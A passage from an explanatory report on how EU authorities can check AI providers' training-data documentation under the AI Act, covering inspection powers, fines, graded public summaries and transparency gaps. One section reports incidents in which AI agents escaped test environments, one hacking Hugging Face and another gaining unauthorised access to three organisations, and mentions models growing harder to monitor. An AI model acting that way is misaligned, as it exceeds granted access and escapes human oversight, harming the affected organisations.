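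Other public bodies can get the file too. Suppose a woman with a three-year career break complains to her country's equality body that employers using the tool keep rejecting her. Article 77 entitles the equality body to documentation it needs for its work. Since the 2026 amendments, the equality body requests the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if it doesn't have them. If the documents don't settle the matter, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the tool.

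### When the answer lies with another company

The investigation may soon have to examine the language model. If the tool marks down career breaks, the cause could be the recruiters' decisions in the 40,000 applications or something the model learned from the web before the tool's provider started using it. The provider can hand over the applications, but it never had the 15 trillion training tokens. If it reaches the model through an online service, it doesn't have the weights either.

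The written agreement that Article 25 requires between the two companies is meant to cover this gap. In the example, it might require the model's provider to share the results of its bias tests and let the tool's maker run the same CVs through the untuned model, which would show whether the problem was there from the start. Since the Omnibus, a company that breaches this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the amended penalties on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page. No such fine was listed before. But the two companies still settle the details themselves, and a start-up negotiating with one of the world's largest technology firms may not get much more than the standard documents.

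If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, and has made all appropriate efforts to obtain it, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. Under Article 75(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged, the AI Office must supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant. Unless it uses the Commission's powers over models to get more, the AI Office may have nothing better to send than the documentation form that the model's provider filled in. That form is another self-description, though possibly a better one than the authority already had.

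### The price of a false answer

A provider that gives a notified body or a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and since 2026 also for small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two. If the CV tool's provider is a medium-sized company with an annual turnover of €20 million, it could be fined up to €200,000 for a misleading answer.

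That fine applies only to replies, so it doesn't cover a false figure in a file that nobody asks for. Bad documentation can still breach the provider's other duties, for which the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600,000 for this company.

Under these two limits, a company whose true data would reveal a breach risks a fine of up to €600,000 if it answers honestly. If it lies and the authority finds out, it risks up to €800,000 for the breach and the lie together. If the authority always imposed the maximum, lying would cost less on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 75%. In practice, authorities have to take cooperation into account when they set a fine, which reduces what an honest company pays. They can also order a tool off the market, which might hurt a company with one product more than either fine. But the penalties only work if a false answer is likely to come out,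 so they can't make up for weak checking.

### Standards and inspectors

Most providers will try to show compliance by following harmonised standards. The European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can overcome that presumption, but it has to prove that the system breaks the law.

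The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the summer of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It is of limited help in checking claims about training because it concerns how the company organises its work. A provider can have an excellent procedure for recording the composition of its datasets, and the person in charge can still write 48% where the right number is 38%. The standards on dataset quality and bias planned in the same series would be more directly relevant to claim 5.

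The gap in standards also affects who can assess biometric systems. A provider can assess its own system only if it has applied standards for the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. A standard on quality management alone is not enough. Unless the missing standards, or a substitute from the Commission, arrive by December 2027, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body to assess them.

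On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a standard decides what counts as adequate evidence about training data, it matters which experts helped write it, and companies that sell AI have both the knowledge and the motive to take part.

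Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities under the AI Act, and their slowness helped to delay the high-risk rules. The Omnibus doesn't give the number of authorities or notified bodies in place, but its stopgap for notified bodies suggests that legislators expected a shortage. Bodies already notified under product laws, such as the one on medical devices, can assess AI in those products for 18 months without a separate designation under the AI Act, if they have already passed checks on matters such as independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The high-risk duties for AI in products begin about six months later, which leaves little time to process the applications.

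There are no notified bodies for hiring software. The Omnibus added a list of codes that define what a body can be designated to assess, and none of them covers a CV-screening tool. Eleven codes are for regulated products and three are for biometrics (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition). A body can combine these with codes for particular technologies.

### The case for self-assessment

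Defenders of self-assessment can point out that the EU relies on it for many ordinary products, and that outside assessment takes time and money. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth around €170,000, or about 2% to 4% of its value. A small company would notice that expense but could probably pay it. The delay could hurt more. If a handful of notified bodies had to examine every hiring, credit and education tool in Europe, a company could wait months for an assessment, and would have to wait again after every substantial modification.

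Expertise is a better argument for limiting the role of notified bodies. Recital 125 of the Act justifies the limit on the grounds that today's certifiers have experience in product safety and that the risks here are different. People who know how to test a pacemaker don't necessarily know how to look for sex discrimination in a language model, and the provider's engineers know their tool better than any outsider. An assessor without the right skills might issue a certificate that reassures employers but means very little. Under the recital, the limit is appropriate "at least in an initial phase" of the Act's application, which leaves open how long it should last. But certifiers are unlikely to gain experience with hiring tools while the law gives them none to assess, and the provider's engineers may know a system well but have no reason to report its faults.

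One argument for letting providers sign their own declarations is that they then bear the responsibility and can't shift it to an outside certifier. The PIP breast implant case gives this some support, since TÜV Rheinland's certificates helped the implants look safe. But a provider is held responsible only if someone discovers that the declaration is false. A rejected job applicant is less likely to discover this than a woman with a dangerous implant, who can eventually learn what is inside it, because the applicant usually learns only that the employer chose other candidates.

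On balance, self-assessment before sale is defensible for a tool like this one if authorities check a fair number of files afterwards. Nothing guarantees that they will, since Regulation 2019/1020 requires checks "on an adequate scale" but sets no number. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, and in doing so must consider how well internal control has worked. It can't learn this from providers' declarations, which will nearly all be favourable, so it would need authorities to pick self-assessed files at random and test them against the data and the product. Even a small sample would help. If authorities checked 50 files and found no false claims, the Commission could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all self-assessed files contained one that such a check would catch.

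## What can the Commission demand from providers of general-purpose models?

The European Commission supervises the language model's provider, which can release the model without anyone's approval and without a notified body reading its file. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine the model, order changes and impose fines. These powers go further in some ways than those of the CV tool's supervisors, but they don't include an express right to see the training data.

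### Requests for information

The Commission's mildest power is to request information by letter. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can request the documentation the provider must keep, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance with the Act. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A law firm can reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for the content.

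For claim 1, the provider reports a total of 6.3 × 10^24 operations on its form to the AI Office. The AI Office could then ask for the token count of each dataset, the invoices for rented chips, and the cluster's scheduler logs, which record what job ran on which chips and for how long. If the logs added up to 8.8 million chip-hours and the file gave 4.4 million, the provider would need to explain the difference.

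All of this would still come from the provider, because Article 91 applies to nobody else. The company that rented out the chips has copies of the invoices, and the publishers have copies of the licences, but the Commission can only ask for them. An invoice from the provider's files is still better evidence than the provider's own spreadsheet, because to falsify it the provider would have to forge another company's document and hope that company never produced the original.

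### Access to the model

If a provider's answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it must first consult the European AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without having to show that the provider's answers were insufficient.

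Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which are interfaces for sending prompts to a model from another program, and through other technical means, including source code. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Under its Article 2, the Commission can ask for:

- access through APIs, and "internal access", which the regulation doesn't define
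- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model

Access may also extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. The Commission can set minimum speeds, and the provider must remove constraints that would seriously hamper the evaluation, such as a limit of one prompt a minute.

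The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that kept the test prompts could tune the model on them and pass the next evaluation without making the model any safer. Switching off the logs doesn't hide who the evaluators are, so they would still need to compare the answers with those from an ordinary paid account to check whether the provider treats them differently.

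The Commission can ask for the weights whenever this suits the aims of its evaluation, whereas a notified body must first try everything else. If the provider's documentation includes a hash of the weights, an evaluator can check the weights against it. With access to the hosting infrastructure, she can also check that the servers handling customers' requests have loaded the same file. Together, these checks would be strong evidence that the documentation is for the model customers use, even if that model runs only online, but they wouldn't show how the provider produced the weights.

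### Who does the evaluating

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It can pick members of its scientific panel directly, choose people who have answered a public call, or run an ordinary procurement procedure.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, and the expert's contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically rules an expert out. The expert must declare any interests, keep the provider's secrets and maintain adequate information security. The provider can object in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

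A flat ban on recent contracts would be simpler, but it would probably exclude many of the people best able to do the job. They often learn to evaluate the most advanced models as employees or contractors of the companies that build them.

### Do these powers reach the training data?

Article 91, Article 92 and the implementing regulation do not mention training datasets, but the rules for high-risk systems do. A provider that wanted to withhold its data would argue that if lawmakers had meant the Commission to have the datasets behind general-purpose models, they would have named them too.

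Article 2 of the implementing regulation may not give the Commission access to the training data, even though some of the provider's employees can presumably open them. Article 2 only fills in the details of Article 92, which concerns access to the model, and an implementing regulation can't create a power that the Act doesn't contain. The Commission would therefore have to argue that the data are part of the model, but the definition that Sun and colleagues propose includes only the model's parameters and architecture. Access to the hosting infrastructure may not help either, because the servers that run the model for customers needn't hold any training data.

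Article 91 is more promising. A dataset is information in any ordinary sense of the word, and "any additional information" is broad. The information must be necessary to assess compliance, though, so a lot depends on which duty the AI Office is checking. Here is a rough guess at how its requests would fare:

| Question | What the AI Office might need | Would Article 91 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did training cross 10^25 operations? | Token counts, chip logs, invoices | Very likely |
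| Does the public summary list the right domains? | Every crawled domain, with the amount of text from each | Likely |
| Did the provider filter out dangerous material, as it says? | Samples, or a search of the data | Perhaps |
| Were all the books licensed? | The whole dataset | Probably not |

The request about dangerous material has a reasonable chance if the model poses systemic risk, because the provider must then assess and reduce that risk. If the provider says it removed instructions for growing dangerous viruses, searching the data would be a direct way to check. Searching the same data for unlicensed books is harder to justify, because Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and recital 108 advises against assessing the data work by work.

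The dataset is small enough to hand over and search. Its 60 terabytes would fit on a few hard drives, and a machine that reads one gigabyte a second could search them for a list of book titles in about 17 hours. The provider could instead keep the data and run the search itself, which would protect its trade secrets but leave it in control of the evidence. Either way, the AI Office would need proof that the provider had trained the model on this dataset and nothing else.

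The powers are only four months old, and it will probably take a refusal and a court case to settle how far they reach.

### Orders and fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to correct its documentation, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall can work for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but it can't do much about public weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

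The provider of a model with systemic risk can also propose its own measures to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and take no further action.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so every provider smaller than that faces the same maximum of €15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, that is nine months' revenue. (Fines must be proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to pay anything like it.)

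The same maximum fine applies whether the provider broke a rule, ignored a request, refused access to the model or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, as long as it acted intentionally or negligently. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to answer or give access, but the official text of Article 101 does not include it.

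This is stricter than the regime for the CV tool, where a false answer carries a lower maximum fine than the breach it hides. But Article 101 doesn't specify whether a provider that broke a rule and then lied about it can receive two maximum fines. If it can, lying becomes the more expensive choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 50%, compared with 75% for the CV tool. Otherwise, lying doesn't increase the maximum fine.

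Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A provider that gave a false token count in October 2026 could still be fined for it in 2036. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect or misleading information.

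### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert needs votes from at least a simple majority of members, according to SpringLex's copy of the rule, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That is 31 votes if the panel has all 60 members.

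The second ground could matter for claim 1. Suppose some panel members notice that the language model does much better than others of its size trained on 15 trillion tokens. They could collect test results, argue that the true figure is closer to 30 trillion, and put an alert to a vote. The alert would give the AI Office a documented reason to ask for the chip logs, though it wouldn't prove much, because better data or methods could also explain the results. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its own work.

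Neither ground covers the claims about books, opted-out websites and rival models. A model doesn't pose a systemic risk just because it was trained on a million pirated books.

### Stronger powers over some AI systems

The Commission can be much more intrusive when it supervises certain AI systems under Articles 75a to 75d, which the 2026 Omnibus added to the Act. These articles cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that they also cover systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as an AI feature in Google Search.

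For these systems, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its data, and record what its staff tell them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* page. They can also seal rooms and records during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over these AI systems |
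|---|---|---|
| See training datasets | Not named | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| See weights | Yes | Not named |
| Enter premises and question staff | Not named | Yes, in the EU |
| Order the company to keep its data | Not named | Yes |
| Charge the company for the cost of supervision | Not named | Yes |

The order to keep data may be the most useful of these for checking documents, because a model provider that has deleted its scheduler logs can't produce them if the Commission later asks for them.

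If the language model's provider had also built the CV tool, then once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Office could go to the provider's European office and copy the 40,000 applications. If the company kept its data in Texas, officials would have to rely on a remote inspection, which Article 75a also allows. The AI Office might also argue that the 15 trillion tokens were training data for the tool, since the tool contains the model. Officials can use what they collect for any purpose under the Act, so they could also use evidence from an inspection of the tool to challenge the model's file. A provider that sells only a model isn't subject to these inspections.

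Article 75b covers binding commitments, Article 75c decisions and fines, and Article 75d the company's rights of defence. Rijo reports that the Commission published draft procedural rules for Articles 75c and 75d on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them before the end of the year.

### What the AI Office will check in the public summary

Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), lawyers at the firm William Fry, write in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* that the AI Office can verify whether a provider has correctly filled in the template for the public summary of its training data. They say the Office will not assess works one by one, check whether the provider trained on specific content, or rule on individual copyright disputes. A novelist who thinks a model was trained on her book would have to prove it in a national court.

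"Correctly" could mean that the provider has completed every box and that the answers are consistent with each other. It could also mean that the answers match the data, and the AI Office could check some of them without assessing individual works. For example, a provider that crawled a million domains must list the 100,000 that supplied the most text, unless it is a small or medium-sized company. The AI Office could request the amount of text taken from each of the million domains, rank the domains and compare the result with the published list. If a newspaper's website ranked fiftieth but was missing from the list, the summary would be wrong.

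Claim 3, on opted-out websites, is harder to check. Scannell and colleagues point out that the template provides no independent way to verify that the provider respected opt-outs, and that the provider doesn't have to disclose how it filtered opted-out works from scraped material.

There is a practical case for the AI Office's refusal to assess training data work by work. A large model's training data can contain millions of copyrighted works, each with its own owner, licences and exceptions, and courts are better placed than the AI Office to decide who infringed whose rights. But checking whether a book is in the data is a much smaller job than deciding whether its use was lawful, so the AI Office could check for the book and leave the legal question to the courts. The novelist now has to prove what was in a dataset she has never seen, because the AI Office has said it won't check, even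 though it might be able to see the data.

### The first requests

The AI Office prefers to start by talking with providers about their practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as "a first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases in which the talks aren't sufficient.

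The first such cases came up after three weeks. The requests of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Under Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but not a formal decision. Article 91 has only one kind of request, and the provider must answer it. The Commission nevertheless seems to allow providers a second chance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can respond to silence with a new request, and a company that ignores that one too risks a fine.

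The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release.

More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. This is a sensible place to start, since many developers had published little or nothing. But a provider that had promptly answered the informal questions and published a complete summary would not have received a letter on either ground, even if the summary was false.

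The next requests followed two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found them insufficient.

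According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

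These cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research activities rather than on the Commission's tools. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption may cover testing inside a laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape from such testing. Training also takes place in the laboratory, but the exemption should matter less for training documents, because Article 53 requires the provider to describe how it trained a model once the model is on the market. A company may never need such documents for a model it uses only for its own research.

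### Are the powers enough?

Christoph calls the powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. A fine of three per cent of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission also acts alone, which avoids the problems of the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce, some with too few staff. On this view, the Commission rarely needs to use its strongest powers, because a provider that knows about them will be more open in preliminary talks.

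Christoph sees capacity as the weak point. The unit that supervises models with systemic risk is small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But the Omnibus gave the Office a new set of AI systems to supervise. It can recover the costs of supervising those systems from the companies, but Articles 90 to 93 contain no such rule for models.

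Other critics worry more about political will. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and two other organisations urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with every step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about computing power, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

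The record so far doesn't settle the argument over whether the Commission is willing to use its powers. The Commission sent its first requests within weeks and publicly raised the possibility of a recall, which doesn't look timid. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, is similar. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

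According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice and to send more information requests to those that don't. This rewards companies for accepting a good set of rules and saves the Commission work. But a company that signs can still report a false token count, and a provider with something to hide has good reason to sign, since it can then expect fewer requests.

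More staff would help with some of the example file's claims much more than with others. A few engineers could check claim 1 against chip logs and invoices, which the Commission has a clear legal basis for requesting. Most of their effort would go into finding out whether the logs were complete. Hiring all 160 people would not help the AI Office check claim 2, on licensed books, because it has decided not to look for individual works.

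## How informative have training documents been so far?

Outsiders can't read the confidential technical files, so they judge the new rules by the public summaries. For most of the first year they had very little to read. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a summary took effect. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data in the model cards, the short documents that accompany a release.

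### The first five summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz tried in January 2026 to find every published summary. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them. Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral hadn't replied.

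They did find four summaries by smaller developers, which they graded along with a file in the online folder for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. That file resembled the official template but didn't mention the AI Act.

Their method breaks the template into 242 questions, called metrics, such as whether the provider gives its name. An assessor scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25, depending on the question's importance. Each question belongs to one of six quality dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade.

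| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Phi-4 file left out whole sections. Under a question about whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model, it had the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". (Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, so a proper summary isn't due until August 2027.)

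The other four show that a developer with few staff can fill in the template properly. Blankvoort and colleagues asked those four developers to discuss the results, but had heard back only from the Apertus team when they wrote the paper. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. That summary has since come out, and its transparency grade is slightly lower, at B+.

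### What a good grade measures

A "correctness" grade is of limited use to a regulator because nobody can score a summary against training data they haven't seen. In *Methodology* (2026), a web page explaining the scoring, Blankvoort and colleagues write that they assume an entry is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. They can lower the score if someone later proves an entry false. Until then, the grade mostly measures whether the summary contradicts itself and whether the developer followed the form, for example by writing dates in the right format.

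Hugging Face disclosed which models had generated synthetic data for SmolLM3, but got 42% for correctness in that section because it put some of the information in the wrong box. The score doesn't measure whether answers are true, so a false answer in the right box would have got full marks.

The section on web crawling has 46 questions, but most apply only to providers that crawled. The Apertus and SmolLM3 summaries got 100% for transparency there because the developers had answered the first question and the assessors presumed that the answer was true. The assessors graded Bielik on the follow-up questions as well, and it got 84% for transparency and 51% for usefulness. It is reasonable not to mark developers down for questions that don't apply to them, but this means that if the provider of the language model in the example file had crawled a million domains, it could improve its grade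 by ticking "no".

Bria's summary is the closest real equivalent to claim 2, on licensed books, because Bria AI reports that it trained the model only on licensed data. The template asks for very little information about licensed data, so the company could get an A for usefulness without naming any rightsholders.

The grades can also be too harsh. Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers who volunteer more than the law requires. Listing extra domains and giving the addresses of individual works each carry a weight of 20, so a provider that meets only the legal minimum loses points. A mediocre grade is therefore a reason to read the summary closely, but it doesn't prove that the provider broke the law.

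### After fines became possible

Providers published many more summaries around the time the Commission got its enforcement powers. On 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, 38 of which it had graded. The average was about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab's running list, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It has graded 64 of them:

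| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+, D or F | 3 | 27 |

Four small developers (Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI) wrote all seven summaries that got an A for usefulness. The 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got a D+ for usefulness. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have now published summaries too.

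The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't have one, including 14 from Google. This number is less certain because it depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it built Sol on top of Luna, one summary might cover both. But the list includes no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two companies the lab singled out in August, so it may well be too short.

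The defects the lab describes are more informative than the grades. Most providers disclose that they used Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive is released in dated versions that anyone can search, so a newspaper that knew which one was used could check whether its articles were in it. The provider might still have filtered them out before training, but the newspaper would know whether it had reason to ask.

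In August no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the main ones. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information about crawled domains in Anthropic's summary. Some providers, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers. A website owner who doesn't know a crawler's name can't block it by name in robots.txt. This makes it harder to opt out and to check a statement like claim 3, on opted-out websites.

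Google published single documents for whole families of models, even though it had trained some of them very differently. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important differences. If the language model in the example file shared a summary with four others, a reader couldn't tell which of the five had been trained on licensed books.

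Some of the statements are also vague. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content. The documents also took effort to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

The lab adds that no summary mentions any of the data sources now at issue in lawsuits over AI training. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because some of the allegations may be false and the template lets providers leave many sources unnamed.

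The increase from five summaries to 80 suggests that the prospect of fines gets providers to publish summaries. The prospect of fines seems to have had less effect on quality, since most summaries graded since January scored lower on transparency than the first four by small developers.

### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data transparency laws tend to fail in three ways. A law has a specification gap if it doesn't require the information that its own aims call for. It has an enforcement gap if nobody makes sure that companies disclose what they must and that the disclosures are true. It has an outcome gap if companies disclose everything correctly but neither their behaviour nor the public's understanding changes.

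To show the first gap, they sort disclosures into levels, from describing the data to handing it over. The EU documents compare with these levels as follows:

| Level | What the reader gets | EU documents that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data, such as its size, sources and cleaning | Both technical files and the public summary |
| 1b | An account of how the developer obtained it, such as collection methods, licences and suppliers | Both technical files, and the public summary in part |
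| 2a | A yes or no on whether a given text is in the data | None |
| 2b | Part of the data | None directly |
| 2c | All of the data | None |

The public summary comes close to level 2b when it names a public dataset and its version, because readers can then download that part themselves. They can't do this for the Common Crawl data whose versions are missing. Inspectors of the CV tool can reach level 2c through their powers of access, but the file doesn't help them do so.

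Shen and colleagues put the minimum at level 2a for someone who wants to know whether a model's developer used her book. The Commission only recommends something similar, encouraging providers to tell rightsholders whether they used an unlisted domain. Even a compulsory yes-or-no service wouldn't be enough if the provider ran it, because checking its answers would still require the data. Even at level 2c, Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to find out whether the provider trained on anything else, unless the inspector already knows what to look for. Claims 2, 3 and 4 all depend on whether the provider did so.

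Even a true disclosure may not help the people it is meant to protect. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can compensate for an unrepresentative dataset by giving some examples more weight during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. This limits what claim 5 can show about the CV tool, even if the 48% figure is exactly right.

Private scorecards have a similar problem. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares AI developers, has ten indicators for whether a company discloses facts about its data, such as its size and composition, how the company processed it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Shen and colleagues accept that this makes companies comparable, but object that the purpose of each indicator, such as protecting copyright or privacy, is unclear.

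Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that focusing on what the data contains leaves the practices, standards and reasons behind it hidden. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, similarly argues that companies decide when they have done enough safety testing, but nobody requires them to disclose this as a decision. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide.

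Many advocates of AI documentation compare it to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues use the history of those labels to illustrate the enforcement gap. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Yet food labels are easier to verify than AI documentation, because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in juice without the manufacturer's help.

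The EU has done more about enforcement than California, whose law on training data, AB 2013, assigns no agency to enforce it. AB 2013 would mainly be enforced through a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum for a model provider in the EU is at least €15 million. Still, a full disclosure could bring lawsuits, since a company that lists a pirate library in its summary gives publishers evidence against it. Shen and colleagues suspect that some developers will prefer the penalty for saying too little to the risk of such lawsuits.

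### Convincing files for systems that don't exist

The technical file for a high-risk system is much more detailed than a public summary, but *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this detail makes a false file easier to spot. The paper tests how well language models can judge from technical documentation whether a system complies with the AI Act. Almost no such documentation is public, and paying experts to write it was too expensive, so the paper uses documentation made up by a language model.

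They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, in three steps:

1. It invented AI systems for eight sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the supervision of exams.
2. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it wrote instructions on whether the system should break that article, and how.
3. It wrote an excerpt of the technical documentation, as if the provider were trying to show that the system complied.

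This produced 120 excerpts, 15 for each use. Marino and colleagues steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. Six people with legal training, some still students, reviewed the excerpts, with three reading each one. They rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to be a realistic and consistent example of a document that a large European AI company might give its assessor. The median rating was 4.

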